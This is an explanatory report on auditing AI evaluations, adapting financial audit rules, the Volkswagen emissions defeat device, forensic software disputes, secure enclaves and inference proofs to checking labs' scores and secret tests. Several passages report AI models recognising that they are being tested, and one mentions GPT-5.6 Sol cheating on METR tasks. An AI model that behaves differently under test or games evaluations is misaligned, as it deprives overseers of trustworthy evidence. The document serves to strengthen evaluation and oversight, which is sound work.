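A financial auditor works largely from records on the client's computers. The client's fees give the auditor a reason to be lenient, but detailed standards set out what the auditor has to do before relying on those records. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron, writes the standards for audits of public companies. Under its *AS 1105*, an auditor who uses information produced by the company should test either the information's accuracy and completeness or the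 company's controls over them. Controls are procedures that prevent or catch errors, such as a limit on who can change a report's settings. The auditor should also check that the information is precise and detailed enough for the purpose.

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the standards that many other countries use. Ireland's version, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023), has almost the same requirement. It gives the example of an auditor who checks revenue by multiplying standard prices by sales volume, which is only as reliable as the company's price and volume records.

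Companies also pass on to auditors information from outsiders, such as electronic bank records. According to PCAOB (2025), US auditors must evaluate this information too for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. They must understand where it came from and how the company handled it, then either test whether the company changed it or test the controls over it.

Suppose a client's system produces a list of 400 unpaid invoices worth $10 million, and the auditor plans to write to some customers to ask whether they owe the money. *What Every IT Auditor Should Know About Computer-generated Reports* (Singleton, 2014) describes how to check such a list. The auditor picks entries from the list and traces them to source documents, which tests accuracy. The auditor also picks source documents, such as delivery records, and looks for them on the list, which tests completeness. Writing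 to 80 per cent of the listed customers wouldn't replace the second check, because a customer missing from the list would never get a letter. The auditor also checks the report's settings, including the data file it draws on and its filters for dates and types of transaction.

Now suppose the system dates each invoice from its last edit, so 20 invoices worth $600,000 in total look new although they are more than 90 days overdue. Every customer would truthfully confirm the debt. But if the company sets aside 2 per cent of new debts and 40 per cent of old ones to cover non-payment, it will set aside $228,000 too little. An auditor who compares 60 randomly chosen entries with the original invoices has about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 20. If the auditor can't verify the list at all, Singleton suggests using other evidence, such as customers' later payments.

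Even with a settled rule, auditors often skip these checks. PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) covers the comment forms that inspectors send to audit firms when they first see a possible deficiency. In both 2021 and 2022, about 17 per cent of the forms described insufficient testing of company data or similar reports. The share of all audits with this problem could be quite different.

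### The auditor's own software

The standards are less specific about software that the auditor uses. PCAOB's *QC 1000, A Firm's System of Quality Control* makes it an objective for audit firms to obtain, maintain and use technology so that their audits can meet professional standards. QC 1000 takes effect on 15 December 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Shares Q&As for Auditors on QC 1000 Implementation* (2026).

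IAASB's *Technology Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) gives more practical advice, though it isn't binding. Firms may require staff to establish that a tool works as designed, that its output suits the purpose and that its users have the right skills. In one example, an auditor borrows a spreadsheet program from colleagues to value a client's intangible assets. While filling in the firm's approval form, the auditor realises that the team doesn't understand how the program calculates the value. In another, an auditor knows that timber prices have been falling but trusts a client's system that shows a sharp rise in timber costs, because the client built it specifically to track costs.

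The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) reports that audit firms struggle to confirm that software tools work, because vendors usually withhold detailed specifications to protect their intellectual property. The problem is worst for small firms, which license more of their software, and some avoid outside tools because they fear trouble with regulators.

AI has added to the difficulty. IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026) summarises meetings with 243 people from audit firms, regulators and other groups. The practical problems they raised included judging whether a new tool is fit for purpose. The IAASB published the first of four guides on AI audit tools in November 2026, according to ISCA's *International News* (2026). The other three are scheduled for 2027, and the guides add no new requirements, according to IAASB's *Technology and the Future of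 Audit and Assurance*. Financial audit therefore offers AI evaluators a well-developed rule for the client's data, but not yet for secret software that the auditor uses.

### Applying the accounting rule to a lab's scores

An AI evaluator could adopt the rule for client data almost unchanged. For each lab-produced figure that matters to the conclusion, the evaluator would test accuracy and completeness, or report that it couldn't. To test the accuracy of Anthropic's capability index, which METR relied on, an evaluator could pick recorded scores at random and rerun those models on the same benchmarks. To test completeness, it could pick test runs at random from Anthropic's computer logs and check that each appears in the data behind the index. The second check would expose a lab that had left out runs with unfavorable results.

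The comparison works well for anything a lab can list, such as test runs, model versions, safety incidents or the AI agents its monitoring covers. It also supports treating a refusal as information, because under the Irish standard, management's refusal to provide a statement the auditor requested is audit evidence.

The comparison with accounting works less well for what the figures mean. Accountants have settled rules on what counts as a debt, and the customer who owes the money can confirm it. AI evaluators have no settled rule on how to measure the pace of research, and nobody outside the lab holds a matching record of an unreleased model's score. An index could be misleading even if its data were accurate and complete. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to define their own metrics as well as validate the company's.

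Financial auditors also have inspectors, whose work has shown the public that many auditors neglect the rule. Nobody inspects AI evaluators in this way. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body, modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### Volkswagen: a product that recognised its test

AS 1105 warns auditors that people may carry out a procedure differently when someone is watching. Volkswagen designed diesel cars to run differently during emissions tests.

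US regulators approved new cars mainly on the basis of laboratory tests, in which a driver followed a published schedule of speeds while the car's wheels turned on rollers. Because the schedule never changed, software could detect it. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that Volkswagen's software had detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. On rollers, for example, a car can reach motorway speed while the steering wheel hardly moves. When the signals matched the official test, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it weakened them, and emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs, rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level.

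The first public evidence came from outside the government. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The engineers put a portable analyser in each car and connected it to the exhaust pipe. They reported in May 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit except on a hilly rural route.

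Two comparisons let the engineers rule out simpler explanations. The BMW met the limit on the road, which showed that a diesel car could do so and that the portable equipment didn't just read too high. Both Volkswagens passed the official test in a California laboratory, so their emission controls weren't broken.

These measurements didn't show why the cars behaved differently. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled about 500,000 cars in December 2014. Regulators tested the repaired cars and found that their emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted to using the software only in September 2015, after the regulators had refused to approve its 2016 models. Outside researchers found the problem with borrowed equipment and ordinary cars, but getting an explanation took a regulator that could keep products off the market.

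Regulators then changed their tests. Within days of announcing the violation, the EPA told carmakers that it would also test cars under conditions drivers could expect in normal use, but declined to describe those tests. The European Union had been developing a road test since 2011 and made it compulsory for new models from September 2017. During the test, a car carrying portable measuring equipment drives for 90 to 120 minutes in town, on rural roads and on motorways.

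European rules limited a diesel car's NOx emissions to 80 milligrams per kilometre in the laboratory, but allowed up to 2.1 times as much, or 168 milligrams, on the road. The EU cut the multiple to 1.43 for new models from 2020. The European road test is more realistic than the old test, but still partly predictable, because it applies only within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style that carmakers know. The EPA's unannounced tests are harder to prepare for.

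### Looking for the same gap in AI models

An AI evaluator can copy the comparison between laboratory and road tests. Part of the evaluation should resemble ordinary use in a form the lab couldn't predict, and the evaluator should report any gap between the results of this part and those of the standard test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 of 1,000 scenarios from a well-known safety test, but in 20 of 1,000 tasks modelled on what the lab's staff ask it to do. Luck alone would almost never produce such a difference, so the evaluator should stop treating the standard test as a guide to the model's ordinary behaviour, even before anyone knows the cause.

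Volkswagen's engineers wrote the conditions for recognising a test into the software. Moritz Contag and other security researchers later searched about 900 versions of engine software and found a probable defeat device in more than 400 of them. A language model may instead learn from its training what tests look like, without anyone at the lab intending it. GPT-5.5, for example, often seemed to suspect that Apollo Research was testing it. An investigator may then find no such code, and a gap between test and ordinary use doesn't prove that the lab cheated, though the test result is no more useful if the gap was unintended.

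Car emissions tests are also easier to compare, because the portable analyser and the laboratory both measured grams of NOx. Two sets of AI tasks may differ in difficulty as well as realism. In the example above, the evaluator would need to check that the model didn't misbehave more often simply because the second set gave it more opportunities. One way is to run the same task twice, once as an obvious test and once with the realistic detail of ordinary work.

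The other difference is that the West Virginia engineers could drive Volkswagen's cars without the company's permission, while an evaluator needs the lab's help to test an unreleased AI model. The lab would therefore know that a test was coming, though it needn't know which tasks the evaluator had chosen.

### Secret code in breath tests

In the Volkswagen case, the company being tested controlled the software. Forensic software usually comes from an outside company, and the defendant can't inspect it. It is therefore more like a private tool owned by the evaluator than one supplied by the lab.

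Drivers in several US states have demanded the source code of breathalysers. In New Jersey, the case *State v. Chun* led to a review of the code in Draeger's Alcotest 7110. The defence's reviewers said the code was badly written, while Draeger's reviewers considered it reliable. The review also found a programming error that could make the final result wrong when someone gave a third breath sample. In 2008 the state's supreme court accepted the machine's results, subject to conditions, and ordered a correction of the error.

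Minnesota's courts reached a similar result with the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, made by CMI. In 2012 the state's supreme court upheld the machine's alcohol readings, but it required prosecutors to have other evidence when one version of the software reported that a driver had not blown hard or long enough. Such a report matters because a driver who fails to give a proper sample may face penalties for refusing the test.

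Neither state's code review invalidated the main measurement, but each found a fault that appeared only in particular circumstances. Ordinary accuracy tests could easily miss such a fault, because most would involve two good samples from a cooperative person.

In a later Massachusetts dispute over a newer Draeger machine, the most serious problem was that the state laboratory had withheld records of machines that failed calibration, the procedure that checks a machine against a known amount of alcohol. In 2023 the state's highest court excluded almost eight years of test results. The accountant's completeness check, which starts from the machines and looks for a record of each calibration, might have revealed the missing records, but a code review or a study of the machine's accuracy would not have.

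### DNA mixtures: is validation enough?

A sample from a crime scene often contains DNA from several people. Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix estimate how well a suspect fits the mixture. They report a likelihood ratio, which for a mixture from two people could be

likelihood ratio = P(data if the suspect and one unknown person contributed) / P(data if two unknown people contributed).

A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed as they are if the suspect didn't. The program must assume how DNA degrades, how much each person left, and which weak signals are noise, and different assumptions can change the answer. In a New York murder case in 2016, TrueAllele's result was inconclusive while STRmix's implicated the defendant, Oral Hillary. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory hadn't validated its own use of the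 program, and later acquitted Hillary.

Cybergenetics, which makes the DNA analysis program TrueAllele, has argued that defendants don't need its source code because scientists can test the program on DNA mixtures from known people and check whether the likelihood ratios identify the right ones. In the company's view, this tests what matters to the court. The company estimated that a reviewer reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read the code, which is about 170,000 lines long. It also fears that disclosure would help its competitors.

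A Pennsylvania appeals court agreed in 2012 that scientists could validate the program without the code, and a California appeals court refused to order its disclosure in 2015. But in *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered the prosecution and the company to give the defence access to the code under a confidentiality order.

The strongest argument for reading a tool's code comes from the Forensic Statistical Tool, a DNA analysis program that New York City's own laboratory wrote. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the laboratory to show the code to the defence. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that under certain conditions the program silently left some of the DNA data out of its calculation. The laboratory had added this step after the original validation, so the published validation described a different version from the one used in criminal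 cases. The laboratory defended the program's results. The news organisation ProPublica later persuaded the court to release the code to the public.

Validation can miss a fault even when the version is right. Suppose an error affects one mixture in 500, and a laboratory validates the program on 300 mixtures. The chance that none of them triggers the error is (1 − 1/500)^300, or about 55 per cent. A reviewer who reads the relevant part of the code might notice the error immediately. But a reviewer who finds untidy code can't tell from it how often the program implicates an innocent person, which only tests on known samples can measure.

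Who runs the validation also matters. In 2016 a council of scientific advisers to the US president noted that developers had carried out most of the studies of their own programs for analysing DNA mixtures. It considered the method sufficiently tested only within a limited range, such as mixtures of three people in which the smallest contributor had left at least 20 per cent of the DNA. A program may work well outside that range, but the studies available at the time were not enough to establish that.

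### What code can reveal about an AI test

The forensic cases suggest three requirements for a private AI test: independent validation on cases with known answers, proof that the evaluator used the validated version, and a confidential review of the code. If one is missing, the evaluator can say so and limit its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that the findings of whole audits carry explicit conditions and lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

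Code review should work as well for a harness or a scoring program as it does for a breath machine, because people wrote the instructions and others can read them. The errors are often similar too, appearing only in particular circumstances. METR's scoring code, for example, once rejected correct answers because of extra spaces. A reviewer bound to secrecy could look for such errors without publishing the questions. The reviewer wouldn't need to read all the code, and could start with the parts that drop data, handle failed runs or turn raw results into a final score.

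Auditors can learn much less from the code of an AI grader than from the code of DNA software. The program that runs the grader may be short and correct, but the grader's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read like instructions. Auditors therefore have to depend mostly on validation, which is harder than for DNA. A laboratory can mix samples from known people and be certain of the right answer, whereas an evaluator usually has to rely on human judgments of whether a transcript shows deception, and competent people may disagree.

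A test for dangerous abilities is even harder to validate, because the evaluator would ideally try it on models already known to be dangerous. The evaluator can at least check that the test separates weak models from strong ones and that skilled people can complete the tasks. These checks would expose a broken test, but they wouldn't establish the score at which a model becomes dangerous.

AI evaluators also lack the power judges used to settle several of the forensic disputes, which was to order a vendor to hand over its code or exclude the result if it refused. If no outsider has examined a tool, a reader of an AI audit can only give its results less weight.

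## Checking a secret test without publishing it

A court can order a vendor to hand over its code, but an AI evaluator and a lab have to agree on what to show each other. The evaluator wants to keep its questions from the lab because they would lose their value if they got into training data, and the lab doesn't want to hand over its model's weights because anyone with a copy could run the model. The public sees neither, so it has to trust the score. Cryptography and special hardware can reduce this need for trust.

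### What each side needs to hide

In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), Bucknall, Trager and Osborne call this a mutual privacy problem because each side needs information that the other wants to keep private.

Labs want to protect their weights, model designs, training methods and data, and the details of their safeguards. A lab may also prefer not to identify the exact version it provides, because it could then give evaluators a cautious version and customers a more useful one. The evaluator needs to know which version it is testing, and often needs one without safeguards. It also wants to hide its questions and sometimes its metric, since a lab that knows the metric can train a model to do well only on that.

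The lab doesn't need to read the questions, but it wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and handling the lab's information securely. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator work, but this exposes the questions.

Current practice protects the lab much better than the evaluator. Evaluators who use a lab's API have to trust the lab not to keep their questions, so the makers of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and withheld their fully private set.

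One objection to secrecy is that a lab can help more if it sees the evaluator's methods. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the lab can share its knowledge of the model instead. This works for most technical advice. For example, OpenAI could recommend compaction without seeing any of the test questions.

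### Openness with exceptions

Keeping a test's questions secret doesn't justify hiding the rest of the test. Canada's AI Safety Institute sets out a rule of openness by default in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry department, ISED. Evaluators should always disclose the test's purpose and method, the model version and settings, the result's uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest.

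Under the guidance, evaluators may withhold dangerous material, techniques for getting past safeguards, and questions that could end up in training data. They should instead explain how they created and validated the questions, and perhaps publish some invented examples. The guidance also recommends different levels of detail for different readers. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can see more sensitive material, and developers may need full details of a weakness to fix it.

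The institute thinks evaluators need to withhold a large proportion of a test set, because a lab can use published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training. It doesn't specify the proportion. An evaluator who follows this advice will have a well-described test that outsiders still can't check. The procedure below is meant to let them check it.

### A secret test, step by step

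Suppose an evaluator wants to test a lab's unreleased model on 1,000 secret questions about hacking. Most of the steps below come from a prototype in *Attestable Audits* by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) and a pilot with a Google model in *Double Blind Evals* by Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026).

Before the test, the evaluator publishes a hash of the questions, the grader and the scoring rule. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. The evaluator should first add a long random number to each file so that an outsider can't guess a short scoring rule and check the guess against the hash. It should also hash each question separately and then combine the hashes in pairs until one remains. The evaluator can then reveal a single question later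 and prove that the question belonged to the set by supplying about ten other hashes.

After this step, nobody has to trust the evaluator not to change the test. But a dishonest evaluator could publish hashes of five tests and later mention only the one with a convenient result. To prevent this, evaluators should record which audit each hash belongs to in a public log they can't edit.

The model and the test then run in an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Each chip derives a signing key from secret numbers the manufacturer built into it. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software and signs the hashes with this key. The lab and the evaluator each check that the signature is genuine and recent, and that the hashes match the software they agreed to use. They send in the encrypted weights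 and questions only after these checks pass.

The lab's code for running the model may be secret too. In the design by Trask and colleagues, either side can hide parts of its code. A tool then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

Both sides still have to trust the chip maker, whose lowest-level software is secret, and hope that the remaining software has no security holes. They also have to trust whoever houses the machine. Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to stop an attacker with physical access to the hardware, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that enclaves are designed to resist software attacks, not physical ones.

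The Google pilot had a weakness here because the model came from Google DeepMind and the enclave ran in Google's own cloud, which gave the audited company physical control of the machine. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break the protection, and that users can often assume they won't. That assumption is weaker when the cloud provider is also the company being audited. Nothing suggests that Google misused its control, but running the enclave in a third company's cloud would be more convincing, though the lab would then have to trust that company with its encrypted weights.

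When the test ends, the enclave signs a single record containing the hashes of the model, the test code, the questions and the result. Readers can compare these with the hashes published beforehand instead of relying on anyone's account of what ran, though they still rely on the chip maker's signature and a complete log. Whoever rents the enclave can switch it off, so a lab that rented it could stop a run and start again. The log should include unfinished runs for this reason.

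Only the score leaves the enclave, which protects both sides. A percentage with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, so it carries about 10 bits of information, while even a small model has billions of bits of weights. But a bare score hides mistakes. People could read the transcripts of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, which is how METR found that it had cheated. A better rule would let the evaluator take the full transcripts out and give the lab only the score. The lab would lose nothing compared with current practice, since evaluators who use an API already see the model's answers.

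The grader has to run inside the enclave too. If the evaluator graded answers with a rival lab's model through an API, the questions and answers would leave the enclave. In practice, the evaluator has to use a simple scoring program or a grader with public weights.

### How many records to check

Finally, a second evaluator inspects a random sample of the questions, answers and grades. If a share *p* of the records is wrong and the second evaluator checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one wrong record is

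1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

If someone altered 5 per cent of the records, checking 60 would find at least one altered record with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. If someone altered only 1 per cent, the same 60 checks would find one 45 per cent of the time, and the second evaluator would need 299 checks to reach 95 per cent. The formula assumes a very large set of records. If the set has 1,000 records and 10 are altered, 258 checks are enough to reach 95 per cent.

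Altering 1 per cent of the records can move an ordinary score by at most one percentage point, but it can completely hide a rare failure. Suppose the model gave real help with an attack in 5 of 1,000 cases, and someone changed those five records to refusals. The reported rate would fall from 0.5 per cent to zero, and the second evaluator would have to read 450 records to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing. For rare but serious failures, checking every record is better than sampling.

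If the enclave has signed a hash of every record, a computer can detect any later change. People are then needed mainly to find faults that were there from the start, such as wrong answer keys and bad grades. A small sample can work well for this. About a third of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath had fatal errors, so a random sample of ten would have had a 98 per cent chance of including at least one of them, although the reader would have needed enough mathematics to recognise the error.

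The first evaluator must not choose the sample or know it in advance. The two evaluators could agree to select it using a public lottery draw held after the test.

### What enclaves cost

Early enclaves were too slow for large models. Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small public model, in an Amazon enclave without a graphics chip (GPU). They asked it 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. The paper gives the extra cost as 21.7 times, but this seems to compare the GPU with an ordinary processor outside an enclave. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on the GPU.

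The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. The compressed version scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed one. An auditor who can test only a compressed model may therefore underestimate what the original can do.

Newer GPUs have their own enclave features, which avoid most of the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran a model with 229 billion parameters on the same machine with the protection on and off. Protection reduced its speed by about 1.5 per cent on four GPUs and 3 per cent on eight, but the loss could reach 30 to 40 per cent with standard, unadjusted software. Both researchers work at the company Confidential.ai, and they measured only speed, not whether the protection holds. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference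 on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that responses took 21 to 30 per cent longer on an older GPU. Even a slowdown of that size adds little to the price of an audit.

The harder task is persuading two organisations to trust an enclave with their secrets. A 2024 trial with UK AISI and Anthropic used only GPT-2, a public model from 2019, and five rows of a biology dataset. According to Trask and colleagues, the Google pilot in 2026 was the first to protect a company's private model and another organisation's private test at the same time. It ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight model, on some private safety questions from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore.

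These tests consisted of questions and answers. A long hacking task would be harder to run in an enclave because the model needs tools to use and machines to attack. The evaluator would have to put the simulated network inside the enclave too, and a test that needed the live internet would end the enclave's isolation.

### Proving which model answered

A lab can also use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method that needs no enclave, to show that a particular model produced a reply. The lab publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint of the weights, and attaches a proof to each reply. The evaluator can check that the committed weights produced the reply without learning anything about the weights.

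Until recently these proofs were far too slow. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best methods as thousands of times slower than running the model. In November, Anthropic and outside researchers released FlashProve, an open-source prototype described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a public model from Meta that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token.

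On one Nvidia H100 GPU, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second when it handles requests in batches, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. The remaining figures come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The lab needs about 39 minutes to commit to a model, and that commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model.

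This is practical for a short test. If each of the 1,000 hacking questions took 1,000 tokens, including its answer, one GPU could prove the whole test in about two and a half hours, and one computer could check the proofs in under five hours. Long tasks are not yet practical. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve is limited to 1,024 tokens per request. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions alone take about 16,600 tokens.

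| Method | Model | Extra cost | Can the lab see the questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave without a GPU (Schnabl and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters, compressed | About 48 times the price per token | No, if the enclave is secure |
| Enclave with modern GPUs (Asad and Grunseid) | 229 billion parameters | 1.5 to 3% of speed when well configured | No, if the enclave is secure |
| FlashProve (Pogorelec) | 400 billion parameters | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | Yes |

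FlashProve protects the lab's secrets but not the evaluator's, because the lab runs the model and creates the proof, and so sees every question. Its advantage over an enclave is that the evaluator has to trust only the mathematics and the checking software, not a chip maker or the owner of the building.

An auditor who used FlashProve on an Anthropic model would be relying on a tool from the lab being audited. That is less worrying than with most lab-supplied tools, because anyone can read the code, and the team wrote machine-checked proofs of the main security guarantees. But Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the formal proofs and the running code all match. Someone outside the lab should check that they do before an audit depends on FlashProve.

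Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) replaces full proofs with commitments and random checks, so the spot-check arithmetic applies to it too. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes compact fingerprints of a model's internal calculations, which can reveal an unauthorised change to the model. The checker has to repeat the calculations, so this method suits someone who already has the weights.

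### What a valid record leaves open

All these methods can show that a fixed model took a fixed test, but not that the test was any good. If an enclave had run the first version of FrontierMath, it would have produced a validly signed score based on faulty answers.

The record also doesn't show that customers get the model that took the test. Schnabl and colleagues propose that labs also serve customers from enclaves, which would load only a model whose hash matched the audited one. FlashProve could do the same job if the lab attached proofs to ordinary replies and the evaluator compared the commitments. Either way, the lab has to change how it runs its service, not just how it takes the test. It has some reason to do so. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that such checks would also help a lab detect tampering with a model by insiders or attackers.

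Like a holdout, an enclave keeps the exact questions out of the training data, but the lab could still have trained the model on many similar ones. The model could also recognise that it is being tested.

### Giving a second evaluator access

A much simpler way to check a secret test is to let a second evaluator read it under a confidentiality agreement. Suppose an expert needs 15 minutes to check a question, its answer key and the model's graded answer, and charges $200 an hour. Checking 60 items would cost $3,000 and checking 300 would cost $15,000, at most 5 per cent of the price of a limited audit. The expert could also notice if the questions tested textbook knowledge instead of hacking skill, which no cryptographic method would reveal.

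The expert can't tell from the transcripts which model wrote them, though, and each additional reader could leak the questions. The lab also still sees the questions if the test runs through its API. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who can see everything on both sides and could also confirm the model version. They expect labs to resist because the labs would have to give up some control over the evaluation.

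For most audits, evaluators should start with the second reader, because a bad test is a more basic problem than a leaked one and the check takes little effort. They should also always publish hashes beforehand, which takes almost no effort. An enclave is most useful for a test meant for use on many labs' models for years, since a single leak would ruin it for all of them. Proofs of inference are worth the extra computation when the main doubt is whether the lab swapped the model.

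## Publicly owned test infrastructure and what audit laws require

A second reader or an enclave can make a private test easier to trust, but its owner can still sell it, change it or stop maintaining it. A public body or a neutral nonprofit could own the tools instead, and several such organizations already own some.

### The government institutes

UK AISI belongs to the British government, which in 2025 was giving it about £66 million a year and priority use of public supercomputers. Labs give it access voluntarily.

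The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the standards agency NIST, so Congress funds it. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, roughly an eighth of UK AISI's budget.

CAISI founded the international network of such institutes in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The network has ten members, and the UK coordinates it in 2026. Members have run some joint tests, but the network mainly produces guidance. They agree that others should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation, and that report templates help with this. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists questions members had not settled by early 2026, including how flexible a template should be and what information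 evaluators should withhold.

### What a public test would need

The harness is the part closest to being public. With Inspect and Hawk, an evaluator can already run most tests on open-source software.

Hidden test sets are harder because a custodian has to store the questions, run them or lend them to evaluators, and replace them as they leak. The custodian should have no AI model of its own and be able to survive losing any one lab's support. NIST does this job in its programme of tests on blind datasets, and the nonprofit MLCommons does it for a large set of safety questions.

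Public graders have made less progress. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) offers open software for collecting the kind of evidence that European rules require, but the verdicts come from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two people checked 96 of the graded items, about five for each type of evaluation, without seeing the models' verdicts. If a grader were wrong on a fifth of the items of one type, a sample of five would still have about a one-in-three chance of showing no errors (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A public body could fix this by hosting an exact copy of a grader with public weights and paying people to label a few hundred answers from each model it tests.

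Public evaluators need less computing power of their own because the labs' computers run the closed models. They still need machines for graders, simulated networks and models with public weights. UK AISI can use Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. American researchers can apply to the National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024. The pilot's contributors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, so even public computing can come partly from the labs.

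Secure rooms matter most for tests whose questions are dangerous. In 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in a classified setting. Anthropic could not have written that test alone because it was not entitled to the classified information involved. Universities and nonprofits rarely have secure rooms, but a government could let them use one. The lab would bring its model, the evaluator would bring its questions, and neither would take the other's material away.

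The last part is an archive of results in a common format. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, results are hard to compare because reporting formats and settings vary. IBM contributes to Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public store for results. EvalEval, the research coalition behind it, also builds Evaluation Cards, which present the results with information about how testers produced them. Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI host the coalition, according to EvalEval's *Introducing Evaluation Cards*. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers 101,843 results for 5,816 models, an average of 17.5 per model.

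An archive can show that two scores differ because one tester set the model's reasoning effort to "high" and the other to "max". But NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that better reporting can't establish that two methods measure the same thing.

| Part | What exists | Who runs it | Who pays | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Inspect, Hawk | UK AISI and nonprofits | UK taxpayers, donors | Little, apart from upkeep |
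| Hidden test sets | Blind datasets; safety prompts | NIST; MLCommons | US taxpayers; member companies | Hidden tests of dangerous abilities that many evaluators can use |
| Graders | Models with public weights | Each evaluator | Each evaluator | A fixed public version with human labels |
| Computing | Public supercomputers | Governments | Taxpayers, with some company donations | Reliable access for evaluators outside government |
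| Secure rooms | Classified facilities | Governments | Taxpayers | Access for universities and nonprofits |
| Results archive | Every Eval Ever, Evaluation Cards | EvalEval coalition | Host and member organisations | The labs' internal results |

The gap in the last row will probably be the hardest to fill. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who build safety benchmarks, found that participants from industry rely heavily on internal tests that they rarely share. Some labs keep these tests current by adding problems found in user logs and by staff who deliberately attack the model. A public body can't get this material unless labs share it.

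### MLCommons: a hidden test with an outside custodian

MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium funded largely by its members' dues, first became known for measuring the speed of AI hardware. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, which tests how chatbots respond to requests for harmful help. It covers twelve kinds of harm, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm, hate and weapons of mass destruction.

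MLCommons obtained the 24,000 human-written prompts from outside suppliers. Developers can practise on half of them, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for official tests. For the first official results, it gave developers no advance knowledge of the hidden prompts and no access to the grader. MLCommons therefore controls the questions, the grader and the official run, which are the things a lab would most want to influence.

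The grader is a group of AI models that MLCommons adapted for the purpose. It decides whether each answer violates a written standard for that kind of harm. MLCommons then compares the model's share of violations with that of a reference, built from openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters:

| Grade | Share of answers that violate the standard |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
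| Very good | Less than half the reference's share |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference's share |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference's share |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference's share |

At launch, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was "very good" and OpenAI's GPT-4o was "good".

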